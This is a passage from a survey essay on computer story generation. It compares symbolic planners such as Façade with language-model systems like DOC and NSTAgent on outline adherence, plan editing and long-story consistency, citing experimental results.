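Even then, the player's control was patchy. Mateas and Stern estimate that the characters responded in an immediate, specific and meaningful way about 25% of the time. Responses were partly satisfactory another 40% of the time, shallower 25%, and minimal or absent 10%. In informal tests, the program failed to interpret about 30% of what players typed. Players also had trouble telling how their remarks had affected the couple, because the program didn't display the relevant scores, much as TALE-SPIN didn't display its characters' reasoning.

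*Façade* largely avoids the choice between blocking and replanning by having little plot for the player to break. Most of its beats don't depend on one another, so Grace and Trip can argue about their holiday in Italy before or after they argue about redecorating. If the player interrupts by mentioning their wedding photo, they talk about the photo and then return to Italy. They are also self-absorbed, so when the program can't interpret a remark, they can ignore it without seeming out of character. The drawback is that few of the thousands of possible sequences differ in a meaningful way. This solution is harder to use in a mystery, because the detective can't explain the blue thread before the maid finds it.

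### Small worlds and better tools

Defenders of symbolic methods reply that authors could have practical control if they chose a small enough world. UNIVERSE, which generated soap opera plots, is a good example. In *Lebowitz's Universe, part 2*, Wardrip-Fruin (2006) judges that its small stock of plot fragments was enough to produce stories more varied than MINSTREL's and more structured than TALE-SPIN's. It helped that soap operas reuse the same few troubles.

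Planning can also take less work than writing every branch by hand. A story with ten two-way choices needs 1,024 endings if its branches never rejoin. Riedl and Young (2006) argue in *From Linear Story Generation to Branching Story Graphs* that a system which checks the player's actions against a plan can express the same stories as a hand-made branching structure. Amos-Binks notes in *Problem Formulation for Accommodation Support in Plan-Based Interactive Narratives* that a planner can generate the branches from a description of the world. Someone still has to write that description, but its rules can serve many branches.

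Better tools could reduce the labour further. Mateas and Stern turned the general structure of a beat into a template to copy and modify, and proposed a tool that would produce the detailed code from a more abstract description. Some current systems, such as the one in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026), use language models to propose events while keeping a symbolic record of the world that people can inspect.

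The defenders are right that control was possible, but it was mostly limited to people who could program. Mateas and Stern call authoring with their system "possible, but not necessarily easy", and they doubt that tools that require no programming will ever be enough. Stern's defence of MINSTREL likewise relies on people who are both writers and programmers. He says a web page where untrained users enter knowledge wouldn't work.

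### Ryan's comparison with ChatGPT

Ryan judges story generators by whether they represent the logic of their plots, whether their stories are interesting, and how many different stories they can produce from their built-in knowledge. The old programs do best on the first test. ChatGPT is far ahead of them in fluency and range, and it will revise a story in response to an ordinary request, such as to make it sadder. Ryan also rejects the idea that it strings words together without understanding them. She asked it every question she could think of about the characters' motives in "The Fox and the Crow" and found no fault in its answers. She still studies the old programs because people know how MINSTREL worked but have only a rudimentary idea of how language models work.

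Ryan's evidence about ChatGPT comes from informal experiments with an unspecified version, so her complaints about its characters and endings may not apply to current models. The difference in how people correct mistakes in the two kinds of system is more likely to last. Turner could find the method that had given Grunfeld the wrong wound and correct it for later stories. Ryan often found logical inconsistencies in ChatGPT's stories, but she had no rule to fix and could only ask for a correction, which often had further problems. When she requested a 200,000-word story about a woman who has affairs and kills herself, ChatGPT offered to write an outline and asked her for more details.

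## How closely do language models follow an outline?

ChatGPT's offer to outline Ryan's novel followed standard practice. Since 2018, neural story generators have written some kind of plan before the story itself. They avoid the most laborious part of building symbolic systems, because nobody has to write rules about things like singing crows and falling cheese. But unlike a symbolic program, a language model can depart from its plan, because the outline is just another part of its prompt and nothing enforces it.

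### From a premise to a three-point outline

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin's *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used one network to write a short premise and another to write a story from it, according to Alabdulkarim and colleagues. People preferred these stories to those of a comparable model without the premise stage, though the premises were often generic and the stories dull and repetitive. Plan-and-Write (2019) expanded a title into a storyline and wrote the story from both. Its stories also beat those of simpler models, but they still contained repetition, off-topic passages and contradictions.

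Re3 (2022) applied the idea to stories of more than 2,000 words. Its plan had a setting, a list of characters and a three-point outline, roughly a beginning, middle and end. For each new passage, Re3 put the relevant parts of the plan and of the story so far into the prompt. The model wrote several continuations, and scoring models picked the one that best fitted the outline and the preceding text. In *DOC*, which describes a successor to Re3, the same four researchers (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) acknowledge that many of Re3's stories left out parts of even a three-point outline, and that some were almost entirely off topic. Picking the best of several continuations doesn't help if all of them leave out the same outline point.

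### How DOC grows an outline

Detailed Outline Control (DOC) plans in much more detail and steers the text towards the plan while the model is writing.

DOC starts from a premise of 30 to 60 words and produces a setting, a cast and a few main events. It then divides each main event into smaller ones, usually two or three, and divides those the same way, finishing each level before it starts the next. In the mystery, "The sister steals the necklace" might become "She copies the key to the jewel case" and "She takes the necklace during dinner". At the next level, copying the key might become "She borrows the key from the owner" and "She has a locksmith cut a copy". The outlines for the test stories had three levels. DOC writes a passage for each event at the lowest level, called a leaf. The stories averaged about 3,500 words.

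To add an event to an outline, DOC prompts a version of GPT-3 with the parent event, the larger events above it, and what comes before and after on each level. The model generates several candidates, and DOC discards any that are badly formed or repeat another part of the outline. If the new event is the first under its parent, DOC picks the remaining candidate closest in meaning to the parent. Otherwise, it chooses with a small model trained to detect events in the wrong order. The training data were very short stories in which one sentence had been moved. If no candidate survives, DOC leaves the parent event undivided.

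Each leaf also gets a place, a list of characters, and the facts the outline has established about them by that point, so an early passage about the sister would not describe her as a thief.

### How the controller changes the words

A more detailed outline is harder to follow, since there are more ways to depart from it. DOC's answer is a controller, a second language model with 350 million parameters that works alongside the 175-billion-parameter model writing the story. For each possible next token, the controller estimates how likely it is that a passage beginning this way matches the current leaf. DOC then shifts the large model's probabilities, in effect as follows:

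adjusted probability ∝ large model's probability × (estimated match)^strength

Suppose the leaf is "The sister goes upstairs" and the passage so far is "She put down her glass and". The large model gives "laughed" a probability of 20% and "left" 10%. The controller estimates the chance of matching the leaf as 0.2 after "laughed" and 0.8 after "left". At strength 0, the controller has no effect, and "laughed" is twice as likely as "left". At strength 1, multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.04 for "laughed" and 0.08 for "left", so "left" is twice as likely. At strength 2, "left" is eight times as likely.

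Yang and colleagues trained the controller on story passages paired with summaries, some correct and some taken from elsewhere in the same story. Because every training passage was right or wrong from beginning to end, the controller unexpectedly learned to approve anything that started well, and longer generated passages soon strayed. They fixed this by splicing training passages together. Some began by matching the summary and then continued with text from another part of the story, which taught the controller to notice drift. Others began with the wrong text and then switched to the right one, which taught it to reward a recovery.

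Too little control lets the story wander, while too much makes it narrow and repetitive. DOC therefore starts each leaf of the outline at control strength 0, so the large model writes a little from the prompt alone. If scoring models rate the text as coherent and as covering the leaf's event, DOC moves on to the next leaf. Otherwise, it raises the strength and generates more text. Passages that follow the outline without added control thus avoid its side effects. But if the scoring models wrongly indicate that the text has covered an event, DOC moves on too early.

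### What readers found

Yang and colleagues compared DOC with Re3 on 20 stories, giving both systems the same large model, setting and main events, but Re3 a slightly smaller cast. Human judges read two passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words about the same main event and decided which was more coherent, more relevant to the outline and more interesting, with the option to answer "both" or "neither". The comparison also included a simpler system that was given only the premise, the current main event and the most recent text. In a further test on ten stories, the researchers removed one part of DOC at a time.

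| DOC compared with | Coherent | Relevant to the outline | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re3 | 67.6% v 45.1% | 65.3% v 37.1% | 60.1% v 39.4% |
| Simpler system | 80.8% v 38.0% | 78.9% v 25.4% | 69.5% v 25.4% |
| DOC without the detailed outline | 73.5% v 61.8% | 64.7% v 41.2% | 66.7% v 57.8% |
| DOC without the controller | 70.6% v 62.7% | 73.5% v 52.0% | 50.0% v 58.8% |

DOC's figure comes first in each cell. DOC clearly beat both rival systems. Judges compared passages in pairs, so the percentages mean little outside each comparison. For example, they rated DOC's passages "coherent" 67.6% of the time against Re3 and 80.8% of the time against the other, weaker system.

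When the researchers removed either the detailed outline or the controller, relevance fell by more than 20 points, so both parts helped the text stick to its main events. The differences in coherence and interest were too small to be statistically significant with ten stories. The detailed outline seemed to make stories more interesting, probably because it gave them more events, while the controller seemed to make them slightly less interesting. The version without the detailed outline also used passages of fixed length and a constant control strength, so that comparison doesn't fully isolate the outline's effect.

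These judgements concern main events, and a 1,200-word passage can describe the theft of a necklace while leaving out most of what the outline says about it. So for each leaf of the outline, an annotator also decided whether the event happened in the passage written for it or in the passages just before and after. DOC carried out 58.5% of the leaves, compared with 37.8% without the controller.

At this rate, about eight leaves of a twenty-leaf outline would be missing from the story, even counting events that appeared one passage early or late. Only one person judged each leaf, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result is far below what an editor would need. These omissions are especially bad for a mystery. The theft would probably be included because it is a main event, but the maid's discovery of the blue thread could be missing because it is the kind of detail found in a leaf.

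Some of the events that DOC carried out would probably have happened anyway, such as two people who have fallen in love starting to date. The 58.5% figure therefore presumably overstates the outline's influence on the details. Nobody counted how many leaves happened to match events in stories written without the detailed outline.

### Why an event goes missing

Some leaves are hard to carry out because they are vague. One of DOC's outlines includes the event "Shannon learns that the truth is much more than just a story." A writer could spend a page on this event without an annotator agreeing that it had happened. Yang and colleagues note that some leaves were too vague and others were divided too far.

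A leaf can also be clear but not fit the point the story has reached. One prompt in the paper comes from a story about Daisy, a hardware-store owner with cancer. The outline has already said, in slightly different words, that her treatment is difficult and that the townspeople support her. In the current leaf, they help her through it until she beats the disease. But in the text, Daisy has just told her daughter that she is leaving the next day to find out whether she can join a trial of an experimental treatment. The next passage must either rush through her whole recovery or fall further behind the outline.

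Even when the lowest-level items in an outline are sensible, a model may not follow them because the control steering it toward the outline is too weak. Strengthening that control may make the prose worse. A program designed only to follow the outline could write "The sister goes upstairs" and stop, which would match the plan perfectly but make a poor chapter.

A model may also write events too early. DOC includes the next leaf in the prompt so that the model can prepare for what comes next. When the researchers tried this with Re3, the model sometimes wrote the future event straight away. DOC's controller reduces the problem by steering the text towards the current leaf. An early event can do more damage than a missing one. If the detective names the sister while everyone is still at dinner, the next seven chapters can no longer build up to that reveal.

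*Planning Beyond Text* describes DOC as imposing strict constraints that keep the text in line with its outline, but this describes the design's aim better than its result. *STORYTELLER* (2025) similarly describes its own writing stage as strictly following a list of plot points, but instructing a model to follow a plan doesn't show that it did.

### Do newer models do better?

Current models probably follow outlines more closely than OPT-175B, the model that wrote DOC's stories. OPT-175B was trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, and it could process only 1,024 tokens at once, much less than a whole story. A current model is trained to do what the prompt asks and can process the entire outline along with tens of thousands of words of story. It would be surprising if a leading model in late 2026 missed two in five outlined events in a 3,500-word story.

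Tests of newer models support some of this optimism, but they measure different things from DOC's count. *LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nonfiction. A model summarised each section of a real document in four or five sentences, then various models wrote the document again, section by section, from the summaries. For research papers, a judge model scored GPT-4o at 87 out of 100 for following the plan and Qwen2.5-72B at 88.

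Those scores overstate how closely the models followed the plan. To test the judge, Wu and colleagues replaced some of Qwen's sections with sections from other generated texts. The score fell from 88 to 69 with half the sections replaced, and was still 52 with 90% replaced. A score of 88 therefore can't mean that the model carried out 88% of the plan. GPT-4o scored 82 when it wrote the papers in one go, even though it produced only about a fifth of the requested length.

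The task was also easier than DOC's. Each plan came from a finished paper, so every item fitted somewhere and the items were in a logical order. The plans were detailed too, averaging about 1,000 words for papers of about 4,750 words.

Evidence about book-length fiction is less encouraging. Zierstek and colleagues scored how well each chapter written by their 14-billion-parameter model followed its own plan. The average score was 73.1% for chapter 1, 65.4% for chapter 2 and 50.8% for the last chapter they evaluated. Scores after the first chapter ranged from 37.2% to 65.5% and generally declined. The percentages are converted from grades on a scale from 1 to 7, so 50.8% is a mediocre grade of about 4 and doesn't mean that half the planned events were missing.

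Adherence drops early partly because the model plans and writes chapter 1 straight from the plan of the whole book, and plans the other chapters only afterwards. The long decline that follows is more worrying, and Zierstek and colleagues themselves consider the adherence too poor for reliable books. Neither a shortage of planning nor poor adherence in the training data explains this decline. Plans made up about 43% of a typical training example, and they were summaries of the books, so each book followed its plan about as well as a book can.

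The same model often lost a request before it had written any prose. It first turned the user's prompt into a short preview of the book, then the preview into a full plan. For original fiction, the preview scored 93.7% for following the prompt, but the plan scored only 54.2% for following the preview. For fan fiction the second figure was 28.1%. An editor who asked for the gardener to be the thief might see him in the preview and find that the plan had forgotten him. At least she could catch this by reading the plan, which is much quicker than reading the book. (The first chapter scored 39.2% against the plan of the whole book, but one chapter can hardly carry out a book's worth of events.)

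The most objective test uses instructions much simpler than plot events. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write texts of 5 to 500 sections in a single response. Certain sections had to begin with a given letter, include a given word and deal with a given theme. Most models handled texts of up to 50 sections. In the longest task, 100 of the 500 sections carried such instructions, and no model followed more than 40 of them correctly. Models also stopped early, or wrote the first few sections and skipped to the last.

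He and colleagues examined attention in two small models to look for an explanation. Attention to the instructions normally rose at the start of each new section, as if the model were retrieving the next instruction. In one model, these peaks stopped after about 1,500 tokens and the text became repetitive. In the other, an unusually large peak came just before the model skipped to the end. The researchers treat this as a correlation, since something else could have caused both the change in attention and the failure.

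Their remedy, which resembles DOC's controller, raises the probability of the next section's heading once the current section is long enough, and prevents the model from ending the text too soon. In a task with 100 sections, the average output was 15,651 words, compared with 6,320 from a model trained to write at length. This gets the sections written, but their content may still not match their headings.

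The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small. Systems that request one chapter at a time also avoid much of the problem, because the program, not the model, keeps track of which chapter is next. Wan and Chen use this method with GPT-5.6 Luna, and score a story only if every chapter is within 20% of its target length. This rules out missing chapters, but a story could still pass with a clue missing.

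DOC's 58.5% is out of date as an estimate of how a leading model would handle a short story, but none of these newer studies repeats its simple count of planned events with such a model, so there is no equally direct figure here to replace it. Two of DOC's other findings are less dated. A text can follow the main events of an outline while dropping many of the details, and some outlines contain events that no model could carry out well. The decline over a long book also remains a concern, although the best evidence for it comes from one fairly small model.

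A higher count would not always be better, either. The model narrator in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) has to keep to the author's plot while responding to a player. But if the player has thrown away the key, having the sister copy it anyway would contradict the story. A detail the model invents in chapter 3 can also clash with the outline for chapter 4, and someone then has to decide whether to change the chapter or the plan.

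## Does editing the plan give people the text they want?

People generally feel more in control of a story when they can edit a detailed plan rather than a sparse one. It is less clear whether they get the text they want. Most researchers have asked users for ratings or preferences, and few have checked whether a particular edit to the plan produced only the intended change in the text.

### DOC's interactive experiment

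Yang and colleagues compared DOC, whose controller steers the text towards a detailed outline, with its predecessor, Re3. Twenty people each wrote a premise, which a program turned into a plan with a short outline of the main events. Each person could edit this plan for up to five minutes, and both systems started from the resulting plan. For DOC, the program then divided the main events into smaller ones, the person had five minutes to edit those, and the program and the person repeated both steps. For Re3, the person had ten more minutes to edit the short outline, so both systems allowed 15 minutes of editing before writing the story.

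| Question | Preferred DOC | Preferred Re3 | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which gave you more control? | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Which passage better followed your intent? | 80% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| Which was more helpful or intuitive? | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Which would you use again if you wanted quality? | 75% | 15% | 10% |

These differences are large, but both systems had a plan that people could edit. The experiment therefore compares a finer, more strongly enforced plan with a coarser one, and doesn't show how either compares with having no plan. It also can't separate the benefit of the extra outline levels from that of the controller. Participants had edited both plans, so they knew which system let them specify more, and this may have influenced their answers about control.

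Participants who preferred DOC didn't always think it had done well. One participant felt little control over either system and thought the passages matched the outlines poorly. Another, who mostly preferred DOC, still called the result far from what they wanted, partly because DOC had confused their invented country, Liberius, with Liberia. Several found Re3's story more enjoyable even though DOC's was closer to what they had planned.

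Editing was also easier because DOC generated each level of the outline from the level above, after the person had edited that level. Someone who changed the thief early would not have had to correct the smaller events by hand.

### Editing the plan or editing the story

In *Plan, Write, and Revise*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Feng and Peng (2019) compared editing a plan with editing the text itself. Their system turned a topic into a storyline (a short list of phrases) and then turned the storyline into a very short story. They recruited 30 crowdworkers for each version of the system and gave them five minutes to write. Other workers then rated the stories from 1 to 5.

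| What users could change | Overall quality, rated by readers | Causal and temporal coherence, rated by readers | Users' own satisfaction | Would use again (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.34 | 2.54 | (no users) | (no users) |
| Storyline only | 3.21 | 3.65 | 3.72 | 1.27 |
| Story only | 3.70 | 4.24 | 3.60 | 1.60 |
| Everything | 3.54 | 3.83 | 3.76 | 1.55 |

Editing the storyline produced better stories than letting the machine write alone, but editing the sentences produced the best ones. People who could edit only the storyline were the least willing to use the system again, although they were slightly more satisfied with their stories than people who could edit only the text. Many complained that they could guide the model only some of the time. It tended to ignore unusual phrases, so adding "blue silk thread" to the storyline might still have produced a story with no thread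 in it.

The readers judged quality without knowing what the users had wanted. Users could also improve a story by rewriting bad sentences themselves, without steering the model, so the high score for editing the text partly reflects human writing. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also suggest that five minutes may have been enough to learn to control one part of the system but not two. Their model was far weaker than current ones, and a model that followed its storyline reliably might have given a different result. The experiment is better evidence that people dislike editing a plan the model ignores than that they dislike editing plans in general.

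### Editing names and questions

Summaries make it easier to check whether an edit to the plan shows up in the text. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a model to write an entity chain before each summary. The chain lists, in order, the names, dates and numbers the summary will mention.

To test how well the text followed an edited plan, researchers replaced the model's plan with the chain of entities from a human-written summary of the same news article. On a scale from 0 to 100, the match between the entities in the two summaries rose from 63 to 98 for one group of articles and from 52 to 99 for another, so the model used almost exactly the names it was given. But the overlap in pairs of adjacent words was only 27 and 41. Some of that gap is harmless paraphrase, but a summary can also contain all the right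 names and make the wrong claim about them, because a chain such as "gardener, sister, necklace" doesn't specify who stole the necklace.

The researchers also used a program to delete entities from the model's own chain if they didn't appear in the article. The share of entities in the summaries that the article supported rose from 75.1% to 94.3% in the first group and from 35.7% to 74.6% in the second. Neither share reached 100% because the summaries could still include entities that weren't in the chain. Human ratings of the summaries' faithfulness to the articles changed much less, falling from 4.13 to 4.09 out of 5 in the first group and rising from 3.31 to 3.53 in the second.

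One of their examples suggests why. The model's plan for a summary about a footballer called Leahy included an invented first name, Liam, and a two-year contract. The program deleted "Liam" and "two" from the chain, and both disappeared from the summary. But the new summary said that Leahy had joined on a free transfer. That detail wasn't in the chain, which lists only names, dates and numbers and so couldn't control it.

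A plan can specify more if it consists of questions and answers. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) trained models to write such a plan, which they call a blueprint. A blueprint for the mystery might include "Who took the necklace? The gardener." The researchers had another model answer the same questions from the finished summary and scored how well its answers matched those in the blueprint.

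For summaries of television episodes, whose blueprints averaged about 28 questions, a model that wrote the whole blueprint first scored 54.5 out of 100, while a model that planned and wrote one sentence at a time scored 70.8. With blueprints of eight to ten questions, the two methods were about equal. Planning one sentence at a time keeps a long text closer to its plan, but an editor approving the opening can't yet see the plan for the rest.

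*Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) presents a browser demonstration in which users can edit the questions and answers to change the summary. It illustrates that such edits can work but doesn't measure how often they do. In the entity-chain experiments, either a program made the edits or the correct chain came from an existing summary. These experiments show that a text can respond to changes in its plan, but not that people find it easy to make the right changes.

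### What writers do with editable plans

In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) tested a system called Dramatron with 15 theatre and film professionals in two-hour sessions. The writer supplied a log line, a one- or two-sentence summary of the central conflict. Dramatron expanded it into a title, characters, a scene outline, location descriptions and finally dialogue. At each step, the writer could edit the result, ask for another version or have the model continue.

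Thirteen of the writers completed a survey. Of these, 77% agreed that they could express their creative goals with the system, though only 23% agreed strongly. 46% agreed that they were proud of the result, and more than half didn't feel that they owned the script. The study had no comparison system, so the survey can't show how much the outline contributed.

Writers edited the plot outline less than any other part of the script. They tended to cut repetitive dialogue and long location descriptions, and to rewrite the characters. They may have liked the outlines or cared more about the lines an audience would hear. People also often leave generated text alone. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs expressing their political views and were told to edit them until they were right. They changed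 only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. The study used finished paragraphs, not plans, but an editable outline also gives people control only if they edit it.

Some of the playwrights objected to the order in which Dramatron made them work. Two said they might start from a theme and find the characters last, and another said playwrights often learn what a play is about after finishing it. Starting with a log line suits such writers poorly because it requires a decision they haven't made yet. Respondents from film and television, where writers commonly use log lines, rated the system higher for ease and expression than those from theatre did.

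Newer studies use much better models but are still small. Zhang and Davis (2026), in *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing*, tested a system that let writers specify how each character should be at particular events, for example timid in the first act and defiant in the third. The system could then fill in the stages between those events. Twelve writers each used it for one short story and used a more conventional system for another. The conventional system had an outline, a single description of each character for the whole story, and chatbots.

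The writers gave the new system 6.42 out of 7 for control, compared with 5.33 for the conventional one. They also rated it higher for meeting their goals, at 6.58 against 5.75, but that difference was smaller and not statistically significant. As with DOC, both systems had outlines, so the study shows the value of more specific control over characters. The three professionals spent 31% of their time generating, reading and revising the final story, about twice the beginners' share, so a good plan doesn't seem to have freed them from working on the prose.

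*TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing writing with a plan to writing without one. The tool stores a document as a tree of outlines, with the text at the ends of the branches. A writer can change a high-level outline and ask an AI assistant to update everything below it. Twelve students made six changes to a 4,000-word article in TreeWriter and six to another article in Google Docs with Google's Gemini assistant. They rated TreeWriter higher for control over edits (5.0 out of 7 against 3.75) and for spreading a change of concept through the document (5.5 against 4.58).

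The two tools also used different AI models and showed proposed changes differently, so the outlines may not deserve all the credit. TreeWriter displayed the old and new text side by side and asked for approval, yet many students accepted its suggestions without looking closely. (Whether people notice mistakes when they do review a plan is a separate question.)

### Changing the thief in a finished outline

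Suppose the outline of the necklace mystery is complete, and the editor changes "the sister" to "the gardener" in the entry for chapter 4. Eight of the twelve entries now need attention:

| Chapter | Outline entry | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner breaks a promise to give the sister the necklace | Still possible, but the wrong person has the motive |
| 2 | The sister secretly copies the key to the jewel case | Still possible, but the gardener has no key |
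| 3 | The maid notices a thread of blue silk on a window latch | Still possible, but needs a new explanation |
| 4 | The gardener takes the necklace during dinner | Needs a motive, a key and a way into the house |
| 6 | The sister hides the necklace in a hatbox | False, because she doesn't have it |
| 8 | The detective finds a tear in a blue shawl | Still possible, but points to the wrong person |
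| 11 | The detective exposes the sister | False, because she is innocent |
| 12 | The owner forgives her | False, because she has done nothing to forgive |

The plain outline doesn't mark any of this. Searching it for "sister" would miss chapters 3, 8 and 12, which never use the word, and would wrongly flag chapter 7 if the sister plays the piano there. The editor has to reread the outline and remember why each event is in it, which is manageable with twelve entries but much harder with two hundred.

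If the plan has causal links, a program can find these entries without understanding the prose:

1. It compares what the new theft needs with what the plan supplies. No earlier event lets the gardener into the house or gives him a key. If the plan also records motives, as IPOCL's does, the program reports that he has no reason to steal.
2. It follows the links that lead out of the old theft. Hiding the necklace requires the sister to have it, and exposing her requires her to have stolen it, so chapters 6 and 11 fail. Chapter 12 depends on chapter 11 and fails too.
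3. It follows the links that led into the old theft. The broken promise and the copied key can still happen, but they no longer contribute to the crime, so it lists chapters 1 and 2 for the editor to reconsider.
4. It follows the links back from the old exposure. The thread and the shawl were evidence against the sister, so it lists chapters 3 and 8 as well.

The program leaves the piano alone because nothing connects it to the theft. This is more conservative than running the planner again from a new outcome, which might replace the whole plot.

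The links show where the problems are, but the editor still has to choose the best repair. The editor could delete the copied key and give the gardener a key of his own. Or the gardener could steal the sister's copy, which would keep chapter 2 and turn much of the evidence against her into a false trail. The second repair needs fewer changes and probably makes a better mystery, but a program that only checks links would accept either.

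The check also misses any link that nobody recorded. If the plan doesn't say that the thread came from the sister's shawl, the program won't connect chapter 3 to the change. And the check misses effects unrelated to whether an event is possible. If the gardener comforts the owner in chapter 5, that scene is still possible but now looks sinister.

Language models can look for such effects without formal links. *SceneWeave* (2026) has a model revise the scenes around an edit and record which scenes the edit affects and any changes to characterisation, setup, aftermath and scene order. In the paper's example, a revised encounter changes the meaning of an earlier gift. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), a paper on detecting plot holes, has a model rate how much of the later story would change if an early fact were reversed. The model then rewrites the story around the reversed fact with as few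 changes as possible. These methods can catch the sinister gardener, but the model may overlook a dependency that a program following links would always find.

Repairing a plan can also make it longer. *Planning Beyond Text* represents a story as a graph of events and uses one component to find gaps, such as a missing motive, and another to insert events that fill them. In one example, it added six events to a ten-event story, including a sequence in which characters acquire a motive, come to trust each other and make a plan. Readers might need a similar sequence to believe that the gardener is a thief.

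### How detailed should the plan be?

A coarse plan is quick to read and change, but it leaves most decisions to the model. If the outline includes only the theft of the necklace, an investigation and the detective naming the thief, the editor can replace the thief in seconds. But she can't use the outline to decide whether there is a blue thread or who finds it.

A more detailed plan gives an editor more to control, but also more to maintain. An outline that starts with three main events and divides each into two or three, then does so again, has 12 to 27 events at its lowest level. With five minutes for that level, as in DOC's experiment, an editor would have 11 to 25 seconds per event. Some students who used TreeWriter also found its tree too complicated for a short document.

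Editing the extra detail is also useful only if the model follows it. DOC left out about two in five of its lowest-level events, so an editor who changed the plan so that the cook, not the maid, finds the thread could easily have ended up with a story in which nobody finds it.

A plan doesn't have to be equally detailed throughout. Zhang and Davis borrow their approach from animation, in which an artist draws the important frames and an assistant or a computer fills in the rest. The editor of the mystery could specify the clue, the theft and the exposure in detail and leave the dinner conversation to the model.

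A writer can also save work by settling the main events before the program expands them, as DOC's users did. At that stage, changing the thief might mean editing two or three lines. Once the outline is complete, she has to reconsider eight entries and invent a motive, and once the chapters exist, she has to rewrite those too.

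## Does a written record of the story's state keep long texts consistent?

An outline written in advance leaves out whatever the model invents later, such as the blue thread in the necklace mystery. A more detailed outline would still be incomplete, because prose always adds details such as the colour of a dress or the time a guest arrived. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* that fixed outlines lead to repetition and contradictions for this reason.

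A program could put the whole story so far into every prompt, but this gets expensive, and models tend to miss information in the middle of a long prompt. It could instead keep a structured record of the story's state, or a summary that a model rewrites after each chapter. Wan and Chen compared these two methods in stories of up to 100,000 words.

### How NSTAgent updates its record

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, works as follows:

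1. A model writes a premise of about 300 words and expands it into an outline. Each chapter gets a title, a description and a target length. A 10,000-word story has about 10 chapters and a 100,000-word novel about 40. The outline then stays fixed.
2. For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the whole outline and the current record, but none of the earlier chapters. It can look things up in them with up to five searches, and can open up to three chapters in full.
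3. The model writes the chapter. The program rejects drafts that are more than 20% too long or too short. The model can also correct up to three passages in this chapter or earlier ones.
4. The model submits one update to the record, and the program saves the result before the next chapter begins.

The update rule treats the three parts of the record differently:

characters after = characters before, with each new entry replacing the old entry for that character

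past events after = past events before + new past events

open promises after = open promises before + new promises − resolved promises

After the chapter in which the maid finds the thread, an update might look like this:

| Part of the update | Entry |
|---|---|
| Characters | Maid: in the kitchen; has the blue thread in her apron pocket; has told nobody; afraid of losing her job |
| New past events | *thread_found*: the maid found blue silk on the library window latch before dinner |
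| New promises | *explain_thread*: reveal whose thread it was and how it got there |
| Resolved promises | (none) |

In chapter 8, the detective matches the thread to a tear in the sister's shawl. The model then lists *explain_thread* as resolved, and the program removes it from the open promises. The past event stays in the record, so chapter 11 can still refer to the right window.

Replacing a character's whole entry keeps old locations and moods from piling up, but it also makes facts easy to lose. If the maid's next entry mentions her fear but not the thread in her pocket, the record no longer shows who has the thread. Past events stay on the list permanently, but the model has to guess which ones will matter, because it is told to record an event only if it could affect the later plot and isn't already in the outline.

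By the end of one story of about 110,000 words, the record had grown to 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length. That is much less text for a model to process than the full story, but an editor would need more than an hour to read it.

### How ConStory-Bench counts contradictions

Wan and Chen measured consistency with a modified version of ConStory-Bench, a set of story requests with an automated checker, made by Li and colleagues. Some requests give only a minimal setup. Others ask the model to continue an opening, expand a plot summary, or fill in the story between a given beginning and ending.

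The checker is a language model that looks for 19 types of error in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules and geography of the story's world, factual details, and style. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes both sides of each contradiction it finds. In one story, for example, a man has blue eyes, but eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes".

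The quotations make the reports easy to check, and some reports are unconvincing. In another published example, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house, and a later passage describes a night when it was full of life. The checker flagged this as a contradiction, but the later passage could easily be a flashback. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish errors from deliberate effects such as surprise endings.

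The benchmark's main score is the average consistency error density of a model's stories, so a short story counts as much as a long one. (Li and colleagues' worked example instead divides total errors by total words, which gives 1.83. Averaging the five stories' densities would give 1.43.) The benchmark's published code counts types of error rather than individual errors, so a character whose eyes change colour five times adds only one to the count. Wan and Chen report both this count and a count of individual contradictions. Their densities below use the second count unless stated otherwise.

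Errors can appear far from the facts they contradict, which suggests why a writer needs a good memory. In Li and colleagues' results, the average distance between a fact and the passage contradicting it was 31% of the story for geography and 30% for dates, but only 5% for slips in narrative perspective. In a 100,000-word novel, 31% would be 31,000 words.

Model judges have trouble with long stories. In an early test, Wan and Chen had a model read complete stories and list the contradictions. It reported an average of 3.7 per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000, so the number of contradictions per word fell by about half. It is much more likely that the judge missed a larger share of the contradictions in longer stories than that those stories were more consistent. When the researchers planted contradictions in an early calibration, a weaker judge than their final one found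 93% of them in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000.

They therefore had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, even if the contradicted fact comes from much earlier. This gives the judge a similar number of errors to list at every story length.

Their final judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 planted contradictions in a test of this method, even with about 100,000 words between the two conflicting statements. But the statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the test is weak evidence that the judge catches subtler errors. The judge also falsely reported a contradiction of the type being tested in a quarter of the cases where the researchers had inserted two compatible statements. It listed each planted contradiction under about four types of error on average, so the counts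 of individual contradictions are probably too high.

### Comparing the record with a rolling summary

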